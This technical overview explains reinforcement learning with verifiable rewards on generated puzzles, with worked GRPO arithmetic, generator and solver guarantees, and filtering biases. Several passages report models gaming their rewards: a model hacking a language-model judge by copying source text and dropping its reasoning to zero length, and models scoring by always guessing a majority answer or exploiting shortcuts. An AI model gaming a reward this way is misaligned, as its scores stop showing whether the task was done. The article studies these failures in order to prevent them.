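# Reinforcement learning on generated problems checked by exact solvers

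## How reinforcement learning with generated problems works

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, the result gets a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For a large language model, the action is a piece of text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check assigns the reward, rather than a human or a neural network trained to imitate human ratings.

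One branch of RLVR automates the problems as well. One program generates an endless supply of puzzles, such as Sudoku grids, mazes or logic riddles, and another scores the model's attempts by the rules of the puzzle. Cost is a large part of the appeal. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building DeepMath-103K, a collection of math problems with answers, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours of GPU time. A generator for sorting problems takes a few lines of code and provides the answers at no extra cost.

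### The training loop

Each pass through the training loop starts with a new concrete problem, called an instance. The model writes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning and final answer. A checking program scores every rollout. The training algorithm then makes rollouts that scored above the average for that instance more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

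Reinforcement learning at full scale requires the model to generate a lot of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run that produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. During the run it was given no worked solutions and learned only from its own attempts and their scores.

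### Template, generator, checker, and the solver that may be missing

An environment supplies the problems and the scores. Zeng and colleagues define it as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. The template is text with gaps, such as an instruction to sort some numbers in ascending order, with a slot for the numbers. The generator is a program that fills the gaps at random, usually with a difficulty setting; in the sorting environment, a higher setting gives a longer array. The verifier, or checker, is a program that takes the model's output and returns a reward.

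A generator makes problems, a solver finds answers, and a checker only evaluates answers produced elsewhere. People often confuse the solver with the other two programs, but it is not part of the triple. A solver is exact if its result (a solution, no solution, or the optimum) follows from the formal rules of the problem.

How the three fit together depends on the puzzle. For sorting, the checker can run an ordinary sorting program and compare the results, so the checker contains a solver. For Sudoku, Zeng and colleagues sample a complete grid and blank out some cells, and the checker tests the rows, columns and boxes of the model's answer, so the environment never has to solve a Sudoku. Their calculus environment also starts from the answer. The generator produces a function, the prompt gives its derivative, and the checker tests whether the model has recovered the original, so no program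 has to integrate anything. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one, so an environment can pose problems that its author could not solve.

An answer is harder to check when the problem asks for the shortest route through a maze. Following the proposed moves shows whether the route reaches the exit, but a program has to search the maze to determine whether a shorter route exists.

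### A worked example

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3 and 7, the target is 13, and the rules require using each number exactly once, then 2 × 3 + 7 is a solution.

The checker first has to find the answer in the model's text. The Countdown code in the training library Oumi, adapted from an earlier project called TinyZero, extracts the equation from between a pair of answer tags in the last line of the response. A checker for the rules above then has to confirm that the equation uses 2, 3 and 7 once each and equals 13. It needs no stored solution, and 7 + 3 × 2 would also pass.

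The model then makes four attempts. The first ends in 2 × 3 + 7, which equals 13, and gets a reward of 1. The other three get 0. The second ends in 7 × 2 − 3, which is 11. The third ends in 7 + 3 + 3, which equals 13 but uses the 3 twice and leaves out the 2. The fourth reaches the length limit without stating an equation.

What the algorithm uses is not the raw reward but the group-relative advantage:

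advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4, or about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on a convention. Statisticians often divide by one less than the group size, which here means dividing by 3 instead of 4. The standard deviation is then 0.5, and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5.

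This calculation is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In its basic form, every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that led to the answer. The algorithm also clips each update to limit how far one batch can move the model, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

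Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second neural network, called a value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. The value model is typically about as large as the language model itself. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the group of attempts at the same problem as its estimate. This saves memory and computation but requires many attempts per problem (64 in *DeepSeekMath*).

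If all four Countdown attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such a group takes as much computing time as any other but contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, so Zeng and colleagues discard these groups and sample more problems until the batch is full. These groups are also the main reason the difficulty of generated problems needs tuning.

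When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is correct, the formula gives a correct rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). If eight of 16 rollouts are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation biases the method by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

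### Where the truth comes from

The arithmetic above is the same whatever the source of the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* itself ran GRPO with a learned reward model. However, a high score is evidence of different things depending on where the reward comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The scores reflect what the raters liked, as far as the network can generalize from their picks. DeepSeek declined to use neural reward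 models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task the designer intended. It kept preference models for general helpfulness, but in the final training stage of *DeepSeek-R1* it used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

A language-model judge is another model that reads the answer, perhaps alongside a reference solution or a list of criteria, and gives a verdict that training treats as the truth. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. Its developers trained a judge on preference labels from other models, then trained their Indian-language model against the judge. On tasks that called for English, the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often just copied the source text. When they also rewarded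 the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. They left the result out of the released model.

Fixed answer keys remove the need for a judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) used 7,473 grade-school word problems and 7,500 competition problems, and compared the model's final answer with the stored one. This method treats the key as correct even where its writer made a mistake, and the supply of problems is finite. In experiments on the word problems alone, training went over the same set about 13 times. Answer keys also work best for questions with short answers. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

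Unit tests check code as answer keys check math. They run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Whoever writes the tests therefore decides what counts as correct, and a program that fails only on untested inputs will pass. The tests may also be machine-generated. For part of the data in *DeepSeek-R1*, the competition sites had not published their test cases, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek then used known-correct submissions to remove invalid tests and known-wrong submissions to select tests that caught errors.

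The rules of a generated puzzle determine whether an answer is correct. A filled Sudoku grid is correct if no row, column or box repeats a digit, and anyone can check that without a rater, a judge or an answer key. They still have to trust the code that applies the rules.

### From game levels to puzzle libraries

Generated training problems were common in game research before researchers used them to train language models. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a set of 16 video-game-like environments that generate their levels at random, out of concern that agents were memorizing levels. Agents trained on a small set of levels did well on those but badly on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In one experiment, agents that always met the same levels in the same order became competent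 at the early ones, but shuffling the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Procgen's designers believed that more than 99% of its levels were solvable but did not guarantee it, whereas a puzzle generator with an exact solver can guarantee that its puzzles are solvable.

Training language models on generated problems grew out of training them on problems with known answers. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named RLVR in *Tulu 3*, in November 2024. They took an existing recipe for learning from human feedback, which used the PPO algorithm, and replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 for anything else. Adding the reward model's score made the results worse. Two months later, DeepSeek reported that rule-based rewards alone had raised a large model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics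 competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's training data already included some generated puzzles, among them logic-grid "Zebra" puzzles and the 24 game, which is closely related to Countdown. Libraries of such puzzles appeared in 2025, and Zeng and colleagues later built 400 environments by hand. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* called RLVR the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, though much of the published research on generated puzzles still uses small open models.

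### Reasoning Gym

Reasoning Gym, the library that comes up most often, is a free Python package of data generators with matching checkers (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). Its catalog lists 102 generators. The largest groups are algorithmic tasks (32), games (18), a "cognition" group of pattern and rule-finding tasks (14) and arithmetic (11). Smaller groups cover logic, algebra, graphs, geometry, code and sequence induction.

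Using *Reasoning Gym* takes two calls. The first specifies a task, a number of instances and a random seed, and returns questions with reference answers and metadata. The second takes a model's answer and returns a score. The first sample question in the documentation is how many legs a sea slug and a deer have in total (4). Other tasks, such as Countdown and Rubik's Cube, have many correct solutions, and comparing an answer with a single stored one would reject the others, so each task can define its own scoring procedure. Each generator also has parameters. Some control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, some change the structure of the problem, and others change only the presentation, such as variable names.

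An exact checker can be simple, as one of the logic tasks shows. On an island of sages, who always tell the truth, and fools, who always lie, Zoey claims that Riley is a fool, and Riley claims that at least one of the two is a sage. A program can try all four ways to assign the roles and find the only one consistent with both claims, in which Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage.

Stojanovski and colleagues also trained models of about 3 billion parameters on these tasks and reported gains on some tasks outside the training set. Larger projects have since built on the library, and its documentation lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super model among them.

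### Deterministic is not the same as correct

Papers usually call rewards of this kind deterministic, which means only that the same output always gets the same reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for instance, gives symbolic verifiers and unit-test suites as examples of deterministic checkers. A script that rewards any response containing the word "therefore" is also deterministic, and so is a language-model judge with frozen weights and no randomness in its sampling.

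A checker is formally grounded when its verdict follows from the stated rules of the problem, as the Sudoku and Countdown checks do. When the question is whether a program is correct, a unit-test suite is grounded only for the inputs it runs.

Even within Reasoning Gym, some tasks determine the correct answer less fully than others. One task shows three rows of digits before and after a transformation, and the model must apply the same transformation to a new row. In the published sample, every digit shifts three cells to the left. Because the first three cells are always empty, the examples fit "rotate three cells to the left" equally well. Both rules give the same result on the sample's test row, but they would give different results on a row with a digit in the first three cells. The checker would then reward the rule in the generator's code, even though the examples fit both rules.

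Grounding also does not help when the prompt and the checker specify different tasks. The sample maze in *Reasoning Gym* comes with instructions to output a sequence of directions, but the prompt ends with a request to "find the length of the shortest path". The stored answer is "up right right". A model that answers 3 has followed the last sentence, but it will never receive the reward from a checker that looks for a list of moves.

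## Generating problems and proving they have the right answer

A generator has to guarantee that the answer to every problem it produces is correct, without a person checking any of them. It can start from a finished solution and hide part of it, or it can sample a problem at random and run a solver to find the answer. Many generators combine the two methods.

### Starting from a finished solution

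The calculus environment of Zeng and colleagues picks a function and asks the model to integrate its derivative. If the function is x² sin x, the prompt shows only 2x sin x + x² cos x. Adding a constant doesn't change the derivative, so the checker should also accept x² sin x + 5.

Sliding puzzles work the same way. Eight numbered tiles share a 3×3 frame with one gap. A generator that placed the tiles at random would produce an unsolvable puzzle half the time, because legal moves from the solved position reach only 181,440 of the 362,880 arrangements. If the generator instead starts from the solved position and makes random legal moves, the puzzle is always solvable, because reversing those moves solves it. The number of scrambling moves is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest solution, though, because some moves may cancel out.

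In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of colored dots with lines that fill the grid and never cross. The generator in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws a single path through every cell, at each step preferring the adjacent cell with the fewest unvisited neighbors. It then cuts the path into one piece per color, each at least two cells long, and shows only the two ends of each piece.

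This method proves that a solution exists, but not that there is only one. On a 3×3 FlowFree board with one color and dots in opposite corners, the line can snake through the rows or the columns. A generated Sudoku can also have more than one solution. Suppose two rows of the finished grid have 4 and 7 in the same two columns, in opposite orders, and the four cells lie in only two boxes. If the generator blanks all four, a player can swap the 4s and 7s without breaking any rule.

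If a puzzle has more than one solution, a checker that compares answers with a stored grid will mark some correct answers wrong, while a checker that applies the rules will accept them all. The generator in *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) avoids this problem by building a full solution with a backtracking search, then removing digits while a constraint solver confirms that the puzzle still has only one solution.

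Starting from the answer also limits which problems can appear. The function e^(−x²) has no elementary antiderivative, so a generator that differentiates elementary functions will never produce it as a problem. A model trained on its output could learn to treat every integral as if it had an elementary answer.

### Sampling a problem and asking a solver

The alternative is to make a problem without knowing its answer. For its mazes, *SVoT* (2026) samples a starting position, a goal and some walls. It then runs a breadth-first search, which explores all positions one move away, then two, and so on. If the search runs out of new positions before it reaches the goal, the generator throws the maze away.

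A solver can also certify that a problem has no solution, which is useful for training models to recognize impossible tasks. In Hitori, the player shades cells of a number grid so that no number repeats among the unshaded cells of any row or column. Shaded cells may not share an edge, and the unshaded ones must stay connected. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) fills a grid with random numbers and has a constraint solver list every shading that satisfies the rules on repeats and adjacency. A separate test removes the shadings that disconnect the unshaded cells. The grid can serve as a solvable puzzle if exactly one shading remains, and as an unsolvable one if none does. Grids with several solutions go in neither group.

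The unsolvable label is reliable only if the solver lists every valid shading. A solver that stopped early could miss one, and training would then penalize the model for finding it.

### Proving that a solution is the only one

Two runs of the solver are enough to prove that a puzzle has only one solution, whereas listing every solution can take a very long time. The first run finds a solution. The generator then adds a constraint that forbids that solution and runs the solver again. If the solver finds another solution, the puzzle is ambiguous, and if it proves that no other exists, the first solution is unique. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) repeats this step to list all solutions, each time requiring the solver Z3 to return a different one.

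Knights-and-knaves puzzles, which are the sages-and-fools riddles under another name, are small enough to work through in full. Knights tell the truth and knaves lie. As in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), each character's identity becomes a true-or-false variable: a means "A is a knight" and b means "B is a knight". *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference* (2021) writes the rules as two formulas, where m(x) is the message that x gives:

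knight(x) → m(x)

knave(x) → ¬m(x)

Together, they make a character a knight exactly when the character's statement is true.

Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "A is a knave". The formulas are a ↔ ¬b and b ↔ ¬a, which are equivalent, so B's statement adds no information. If B instead says "A and I are of different kinds", B's formula becomes b ↔ (a ≠ b). The table tests each statement in all four cases.

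| A | B | A: "B is a knave" | B: "A is a knave" | B: "A and I are of different kinds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | fails: a knight lies | fails: a knight lies | fails: a knight lies |
| knight | knave | fits | fits | fails: a knave tells the truth |
| knave | knight | fits | fits | fits |
| knave | knave | fails: a knave tells the truth | fails: a knave tells the truth | fits |

With the mutual accusations, the second and third rows fit. The solver might first return A as a knight and B as a knave. The generator then adds the constraint ¬(a ∧ ¬b), the solver returns A as a knave and B as a knight, and the generator rejects the puzzle. With B's other statement, only the third row fits. After the generator excludes that row with ¬(¬a ∧ b), the solver proves that no other solution exists, and the generator accepts the puzzle.

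Sometimes only the answer to the question has to be unique. The rejected puzzle has two solutions, but both contain exactly one knight, so "How many knights are there?" has only one answer. To prove this, the generator excludes that answer rather than a particular solution, by adding the constraint "the number of knights is not one" and checking that no solution remains.

A program can check a small puzzle by trying every possible assignment. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) used puzzles with four to six characters, which have between 16 and 64 possible assignments. Their generator tries them all and keeps only puzzles with one solution. Larger puzzles need a solver. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) collected 62,231 puzzles of 94 varieties from a Japanese puzzle community and used a solver to confirm that each had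 exactly one solution.

### What each type of solver guarantees

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. If it finds them, anyone can confirm the answer by substituting them into the formula. If it reports that none exist, it has ruled out every combination. Many SAT solvers can also write out a proof of this, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

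Constraint solvers and related tools such as Z3 accept richer problems, with integers or rules like "all these cells differ". When every variable has a finite range, a complete solver will find a solution or prove that none exists, given enough time. No algorithm can do that for all equations over unrestricted integers, and Z3 may return "unknown". A generator that treats "unknown" as "no solution" will produce false labels.

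Theorem provers handle first-order logic, which adds statements about "everyone" and "someone". If a conclusion follows from the premises, a complete prover will eventually find a proof. If it does not follow, the prover may run forever, and no program can avoid this in every case. Failing to find a proof in ten seconds therefore doesn't show that the conclusion does not follow. To show that, a program has to find a counterexample or establish that no further inference is possible.

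Planners search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Executing the plan confirms that it works. Some search methods also guarantee that the plan is the shortest, but many planners give up that guarantee for speed.

Integer-programming solvers look for the best value of a linear objective, such as the highest total value of items that fit in a bag. They track the best solution found so far and a bound that no solution can exceed. When the solution's value equals the bound, the solver has proved that the solution is optimal. If time runs out with a solution worth 40 and a bound of 43, the optimum could be anywhere from 40 to 43. If the generator stored 40 as the right answer, a better solution might then receive no reward.

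Exhaustive search is the easiest method to trust, but it is the first to become too slow as problems grow. A knights and knaves puzzle with six people requires at most 64 checks, one with 20 people requires about a million, and one with 40 requires about a trillion.

All of these guarantees apply to the formal problem given to the solver, which may differ from the one in the prompt. *PuzzleClone* (2025) tests for such differences. People encode an existing puzzle as a specification, and a program turns it into a script that creates random variants and solves them with Z3 or a custom solver. A second script uses the puzzle's original values, and its result must match the known answer. This catches many encoding mistakes but can miss errors that affect only other values.

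### Reasoning Core

Reasoning Core, a library from a group at the University of Lille and the French institute Inria, uses most of these solvers. Three papers, all with the main title *Reasoning Core*, describe its growth from 18 tasks (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) to 28 by March 2026 (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) and 50 by August (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026). The library's generators often randomize the rules of a problem as well as its details.

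Most puzzle libraries include planning games with fixed rules, such as Sokoban, and vary only the layout. Reasoning Core instead generates the objects, the actions, and each action's conditions and effects. In one published example, a single action makes a fact true of the object it is applied to, and the goal is to make that fact true of two objects. The stored plan applies the action to object 2 and then object 1, but the opposite order also works. The scoring function accepts any valid plan, with a penalty for length. In 2025, the prompt included a warning that the reference plan might not be optimal. The August 2026 version uses an exact search to find a shortest plan and a fixed rule to break ties.

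For first-order logic, a grammar produces each English sentence together with its formula, so no program has to translate one into the other. The model must decide whether several premises entail a hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. A theorem prover can establish entailment by showing that the premises are inconsistent with the hypothesis's negation, and contradiction by showing that they are inconsistent with the hypothesis itself. The generator also has to check that the premises are consistent with each other, since contradictory premises entail everything. In a related task, the model must identify which premises the proof needs. The generator finds the answer by removing premises one at a time and keeping those without which the proof fails.

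For the grammar tasks, a program writes a random grammar, then derives a string from it or scrambles one. A parser counts the string's parses. The answer is "unparsable" if it has none, "unambiguous" if it has one, and "ambiguous" if it has more than one. When the task is to write out the parse tree, the generator keeps only strings with a single parse.

The Bayesian-network tasks test whether a model can distinguish observing a variable's value from forcing it. In a Bayesian network, each variable's probabilities depend on the values of its parents. In one published example, X00 influences X01, which influences X02. In the prompt, X00 is 1, which makes X01 equally likely to be 0 or 1, and someone has forced X02 to be 0. Forcing an effect gives no information about its cause, so the probabilities for X01 stay at 50% each. If someone had instead observed that X02 was 0, the probability that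 X01 was 0 would rise to about 99%.

In another example from this group, the probabilities printed in the prompt give 0.223 for the requested value, but the stored answer is 0.227, apparently because the generator computed it before rounding the probabilities. The scoring function measures the distance between distributions, so the mismatch lowers a correct model's score only slightly, but a checker that required an exact match would reject the right answer.

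The equation generator starts from a known solution, such as x = 2 and y = 3, and builds equations that fit it, such as x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 8. Sometimes it adds a contradictory equation, which makes the right answer "No solution", or removes an equation, which makes it "Multiple solutions". The label has to be correct for the variable in the question. In one published problem, the equations are X1 + 13 = 0 and X3 − 21 = 0, and the question is about X2, which could be anything, so the answer is "Multiple solutions". If the question were about X1, the answer would be −13, even though the system as a whole has many solutions.

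Reasoning Core also addresses the problem that several rules can fit the examples in a rule-finding task. Its sequence task is to find the formula behind a list of numbers. In the August 2026 version, a program searches the formulas in a restricted language for one that fits the visible numbers and is simpler than any other that fits. That formula is defined as the correct answer.

Sileo and colleagues list timeouts, malformed inputs and behavior that changes between versions as problems with external solvers. Their library uses a fixed version of each solver, stores accepted instances, and records checker crashes separately from wrong answers so that a crash cannot earn reward.

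### Minesweeper boards that never require a guess

A fair Minesweeper board has to give the player enough information at every step to identify a safe cell. A unique solution does not guarantee this. Every board has exactly one true arrangement of mines, but the player cannot see it and may reach a position where no cell is certainly safe.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, built a generator for such boards, each with 6×6 cells and six mines. The generator picks a first cell to open, keeps it and its neighbors free of mines, and places the mines at random among the remaining cells. It then opens the first cell, and because that cell touches no mines, the game automatically opens the area around it.

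Next, a constraint solver plays the board using only what a player could see. If a revealed 1 touches a single hidden cell, that cell must be a mine. If another 1 touches the same mine, all other hidden cells around that second 1 must be safe. Each turn, the solver opens the first cell in row order that it can prove safe. If it gets stuck before the end, the generator discards the board. A solver that overlooks a valid deduction may reject a fair board, but it will not accept a board that requires guessing. For the main training set, the solver also had to finish in six to eight turns.

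Many of the surviving boards would still be too easy, so Arora and colleagues added a second filter with two simulated players. Both open only cells that are provably safe. One picks among them at random, while the other prefers cells likely to open a large area at once. The generator keeps a board only if the second player finishes within the turn limit and the first does not. A safe move is always available on these boards, but opening cells in an inefficient order can use up the turns. The filtered set has 9,500 puzzles for training and 500 for testing.

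### How filtering changes the problems

Every filter changes the mix of problems. For example, discarding blocked mazes favors layouts with fewer walls. Suppose a knights-and-knaves puzzle has two speakers, A and B, who each make one of four claims: the other is a knight, the other is a knave, we are the same kind, or we are different kinds. Of the 16 possible puzzles, two have no solution, two have two solutions, and 12 have exactly one. A uniqueness test keeps only those 12. Each includes at least one claim about being the same kind or different kinds, and the share of such claims rises from half to two-thirds.

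That matters because these claims allow a shortcut. If one character tells another "we are the same kind", the listener must be a knight. A knight's claim would be true, making the listener a knight too, and a knave's claim would be false, making the listener the opposite kind, which is also a knight. By the same logic, if the speaker says "we are different kinds", the listener must be a knave. A model that memorized these two facts could immediately identify one character in every puzzle that passed the filter.

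Time limits remove instances less evenly. *SAT-RL* (2026), which aims for equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems in its supervised training data, discards instances on which the solver times out. These tend to be the hardest for the solver, though not necessarily for a language model. Unsatisfiable problems are often slower because the solver has to rule out every possibility instead of finding one that works. Suppose a generator makes 500 problems of each kind, and the time limit removes 5% of the satisfiable ones and 25% of the unsatisfiable ones. Then 56% of the remaining 850 are satisfiable. Generating more unsatisfiable problems restores the balance, but the slow cases are still missing because the replacements have to meet the same time limit.

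In their March 2026 paper, Lacombe and colleagues allow more time at higher difficulty levels, which should reduce this bias, but they do not measure how much remains. They generated ten million mostly easy examples in about three days on 48 processor threads, or roughly 1.2 seconds of thread time each. One million examples from a harder mix took equally long, or about 12 seconds each, so a fixed time limit would have mainly affected the harder set.

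Length limits have a similar effect. In their supervised experiments, Sileo and colleagues dropped examples longer than 1,024 tokens, because cutting them short would have removed the answer. That excludes the largest instances of any task whose prompt grows with difficulty.

When one answer is more common than the others, a model can earn reward by guessing it. In one Reasoning Core task, the model must decide whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes, and Lacombe and colleagues note that the answer is more often "no". If 80% of the answers were "no", a model that always answered "no" would earn an average reward of 0.8 without examining the graphs. It could also get stuck giving that answer, because identical attempts produce no group-relative advantage. The library can limit this problem by capping how often each answer appears in a batch.

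Even when the labels are perfectly balanced, the problems can contain clues to them. For example, if a generator makes inconsistent systems by adding an equation and underdetermined ones by removing one, a model may be able to find the label by counting equations and unknowns. Sileo and colleagues include shortcut solutions among the faults their diagnostics are meant to expose.

Duplicates are a risk when there are fewer distinct problems than it seems. The 24 game asks the player to make 24 from four numbers between 1 and 13. Han and colleagues found that only 1,345 of the 1,820 possible sets of numbers are solvable. A thousand random draws from those 1,345 would include nearly 300 repeats. Reordering the numbers doesn't create a new problem, so Han and colleagues kept all orderings of a set together in either the training data or the test data. Their training data had 13,150 orderings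 of just 1,076 sets. During supervised training of a small model, accuracy on unseen sets peaked at 44.0% after 20 passes through the data and fell to 34.1% after 40, which suggests memorization.

Finally, a solver can certify a trivial problem as easily as a hard one. One published logic example from Reasoning Core lists "Lucy is a funny person" among its premises and asks whether Lucy is funny. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), whose knights-and-knaves generator later projects adopted, includes a sample puzzle with five characters. One of them, Isabella, says that Alexander is a knight if and only if he is a knave. That cannot be true, so she is a knave, and the other identities follow one after another. In the only solution, all five characters are knaves, so a model that always answered "knave" would get full reward on it.

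## Turning a formal check into a reward

A model's output is text, but the training algorithm needs a number. A checker extracts the final answer from the text, parses it into a form a program can use, tests it and assigns a score. A mistake at any of these steps can change the reward.

### From text to number

Suppose the calculus environment of Zeng and colleagues gives the derivative sin x cos x, and the model answers −cos(2x)/4, which is correct.

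The checker first looks for the tags that mark the answer, which untrained models often leave out. When the *SAT-RL* project began training a 9-billion-parameter model, the checker could read an answer in fewer than 20% of the model's responses. The model's starting accuracy of 14.1% is therefore a poor measure of its reasoning. The checker can also extract the wrong text, for instance if a response tags both an early guess and its correction.

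The calculus environment then parses the answer with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic math. The prompt asks for an asterisk wherever two terms are multiplied, and writing "2x" instead of "2*x" could make a correct answer unreadable. An unreadable answer earns −1, less than the 0 for a wrong one.

To check the answer, the program differentiates it, gets sin(2x)/2, and must then determine that this equals sin x cos x. No program can decide equality for every pair of expressions, so such a checker may reject some correct answers.

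Scoring a numerical answer requires a tolerance. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write optimization programs, and during training it accepts any result within 0.001 of the reference answer. In its final tests, the permitted error grows with the size of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 5 million, a result off by 2 passes the test but would have earned nothing in training. If the reference answer is 0.0004, a result of 0 passes in training but fails the test.

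### Four kinds of check

The simplest check compares the model's answer with a stored one. This works when there is only one right answer and one way to write it, as with a yes-or-no question.

When a problem has many valid answers, the checker has to test the constraints directly. For example, a Hamiltonian path visits every vertex of a graph exactly once, and a graph may have many such paths. The checker confirms that the model's list contains each vertex exactly once and that an edge connects each vertex to the next. A checker has to test every constraint, even the obvious ones. A Sudoku checker that tested rows, columns and boxes but ignored the digits printed in the puzzle would accept the same completed grid for every puzzle.

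Checking the constraints is not enough when a problem asks for the best solution. *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which a company must deliver at least 200 tires for at most $22,000. A plane carries 10 tires per trip and costs $1,000, and a truck carries six and costs $700. The company must make as few trips as possible, with no more plane trips than truck trips. Ten plane trips and 17 truck trips satisfy every constraint, but they total 27 trips, and the minimum is 26. Two plans achieve that minimum (12 trips by plane and 14 by truck, or 11 and 15), so the checker should compare the total number of trips with the solver's optimum rather than compare the plans.

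The model can also submit a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check without solving the problem again. A filled Sudoku grid is its own certificate. For a claim that a conclusion follows from premises, the certificate is a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step is valid.

### Where checking is cheaper than solving

Checking a Sudoku grid means looking at each of its 81 cells three times, for its row, column and box. Solving one may mean trying digits and erasing them many times. The difference is larger for Hamiltonian paths. In a graph with 20 vertices, checking a path takes 19 edge lookups and a test for repeats, while the vertices can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion orders. Good algorithms skip most of these orders, but the worst-case running time of known algorithms still grows exponentially.

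The generator doesn't have to search either, because it starts with a path through all the vertices and then adds other edges at random. Zeng and colleagues hardly needed to avoid the search, though. The graph has three more vertices than its difficulty level, and in an experiment with 256 environments, none got past level 12 in the first 400 training steps. The graphs therefore had at most 15 vertices during those steps, and an ordinary program can quickly find a path through that many.

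The advantage disappears when the answer is a claim about all possible candidates. For example, one of their environments asks how many permutations meet two conditions. An answer of 42 can't be checked on its own, so the environment has to compute the count itself. Likewise, the checker can't verify the answer "no path exists" without a solver's result or a proof.

A proof that no solution exists can be short. For example, these four conditions cannot all be true: A or B; A or not B; not A or B; not A or not B. The first two imply A, because one of them would fail if A were false. Likewise, the last two imply not A. Combining conditions in this way is called resolution. It is enough to refute any unsatisfiable set of such conditions, and a program can easily check each step. But for some families of problems, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the problem,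 and checking it takes a lot of computation.

Proving that a solution is optimal requires a bound on how good any solution can be. If the tire company could make fractions of a trip, the best plan would be 12.5 trips by plane and 12.5 by truck, so no plan with whole trips can use fewer than 25. To rule out 25, a solver can split the problem into two cases. With 12 plane trips or fewer, the total is at least 25⅓, so at least 26 whole trips are needed. With 13 or more, there must also be at least 13 truck trips, for a total of at least 26. The plan with 12 plane trips and 14 truck trips is therefore optimal.

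Solvers for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, use the same method, called branch and bound. They also add constraints, called cuts, that tighten the bound before the search starts. Harder problems need many more than two cases. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for writing problems that require a long search, and its scale for the number of cases has a maximum of 5,000.

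### All or nothing, or partial credit

Zeng and colleagues score their environments between −1 and 1, but with different formulas:

| Task | Unreadable answer | Wrong form | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −1 | | 1 if valid, otherwise 0 |
| Integral | −1 | | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Sorting | −1 | −0.5 for the wrong length | (share of positions that are correct)¹⁰ |
| Hamiltonian path | −1 | −0.5 if it does not visit each vertex once | (share of steps that follow an edge)⁵ |
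| Counting | −1 | | (smaller of answer and truth ÷ larger)¹⁰ |
| Minimum of a polynomial | −1 | | (share of the possible improvement over a simple guess)⁵ |

The powers keep near misses well below full reward. If four of a path's five steps follow an edge, the reward is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Suppose four attempts get 5, 4, 3 and 3 steps right. Without the power, their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The attempt with four correct steps then has a group-relative advantage of +0.30, so training makes it more likely. With the power, its advantage is −0.11.

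The powers have less effect when every attempt fails. If two attempts get four steps right and two get three, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the power, as if two attempts had been correct and two wrong. Partial credit produces an update from this group where an all-or-nothing reward would not, but the update helps only if near misses lead toward solutions. A list with two numbers swapped is almost sorted, but a path with one missing edge may have little in common with any valid path.

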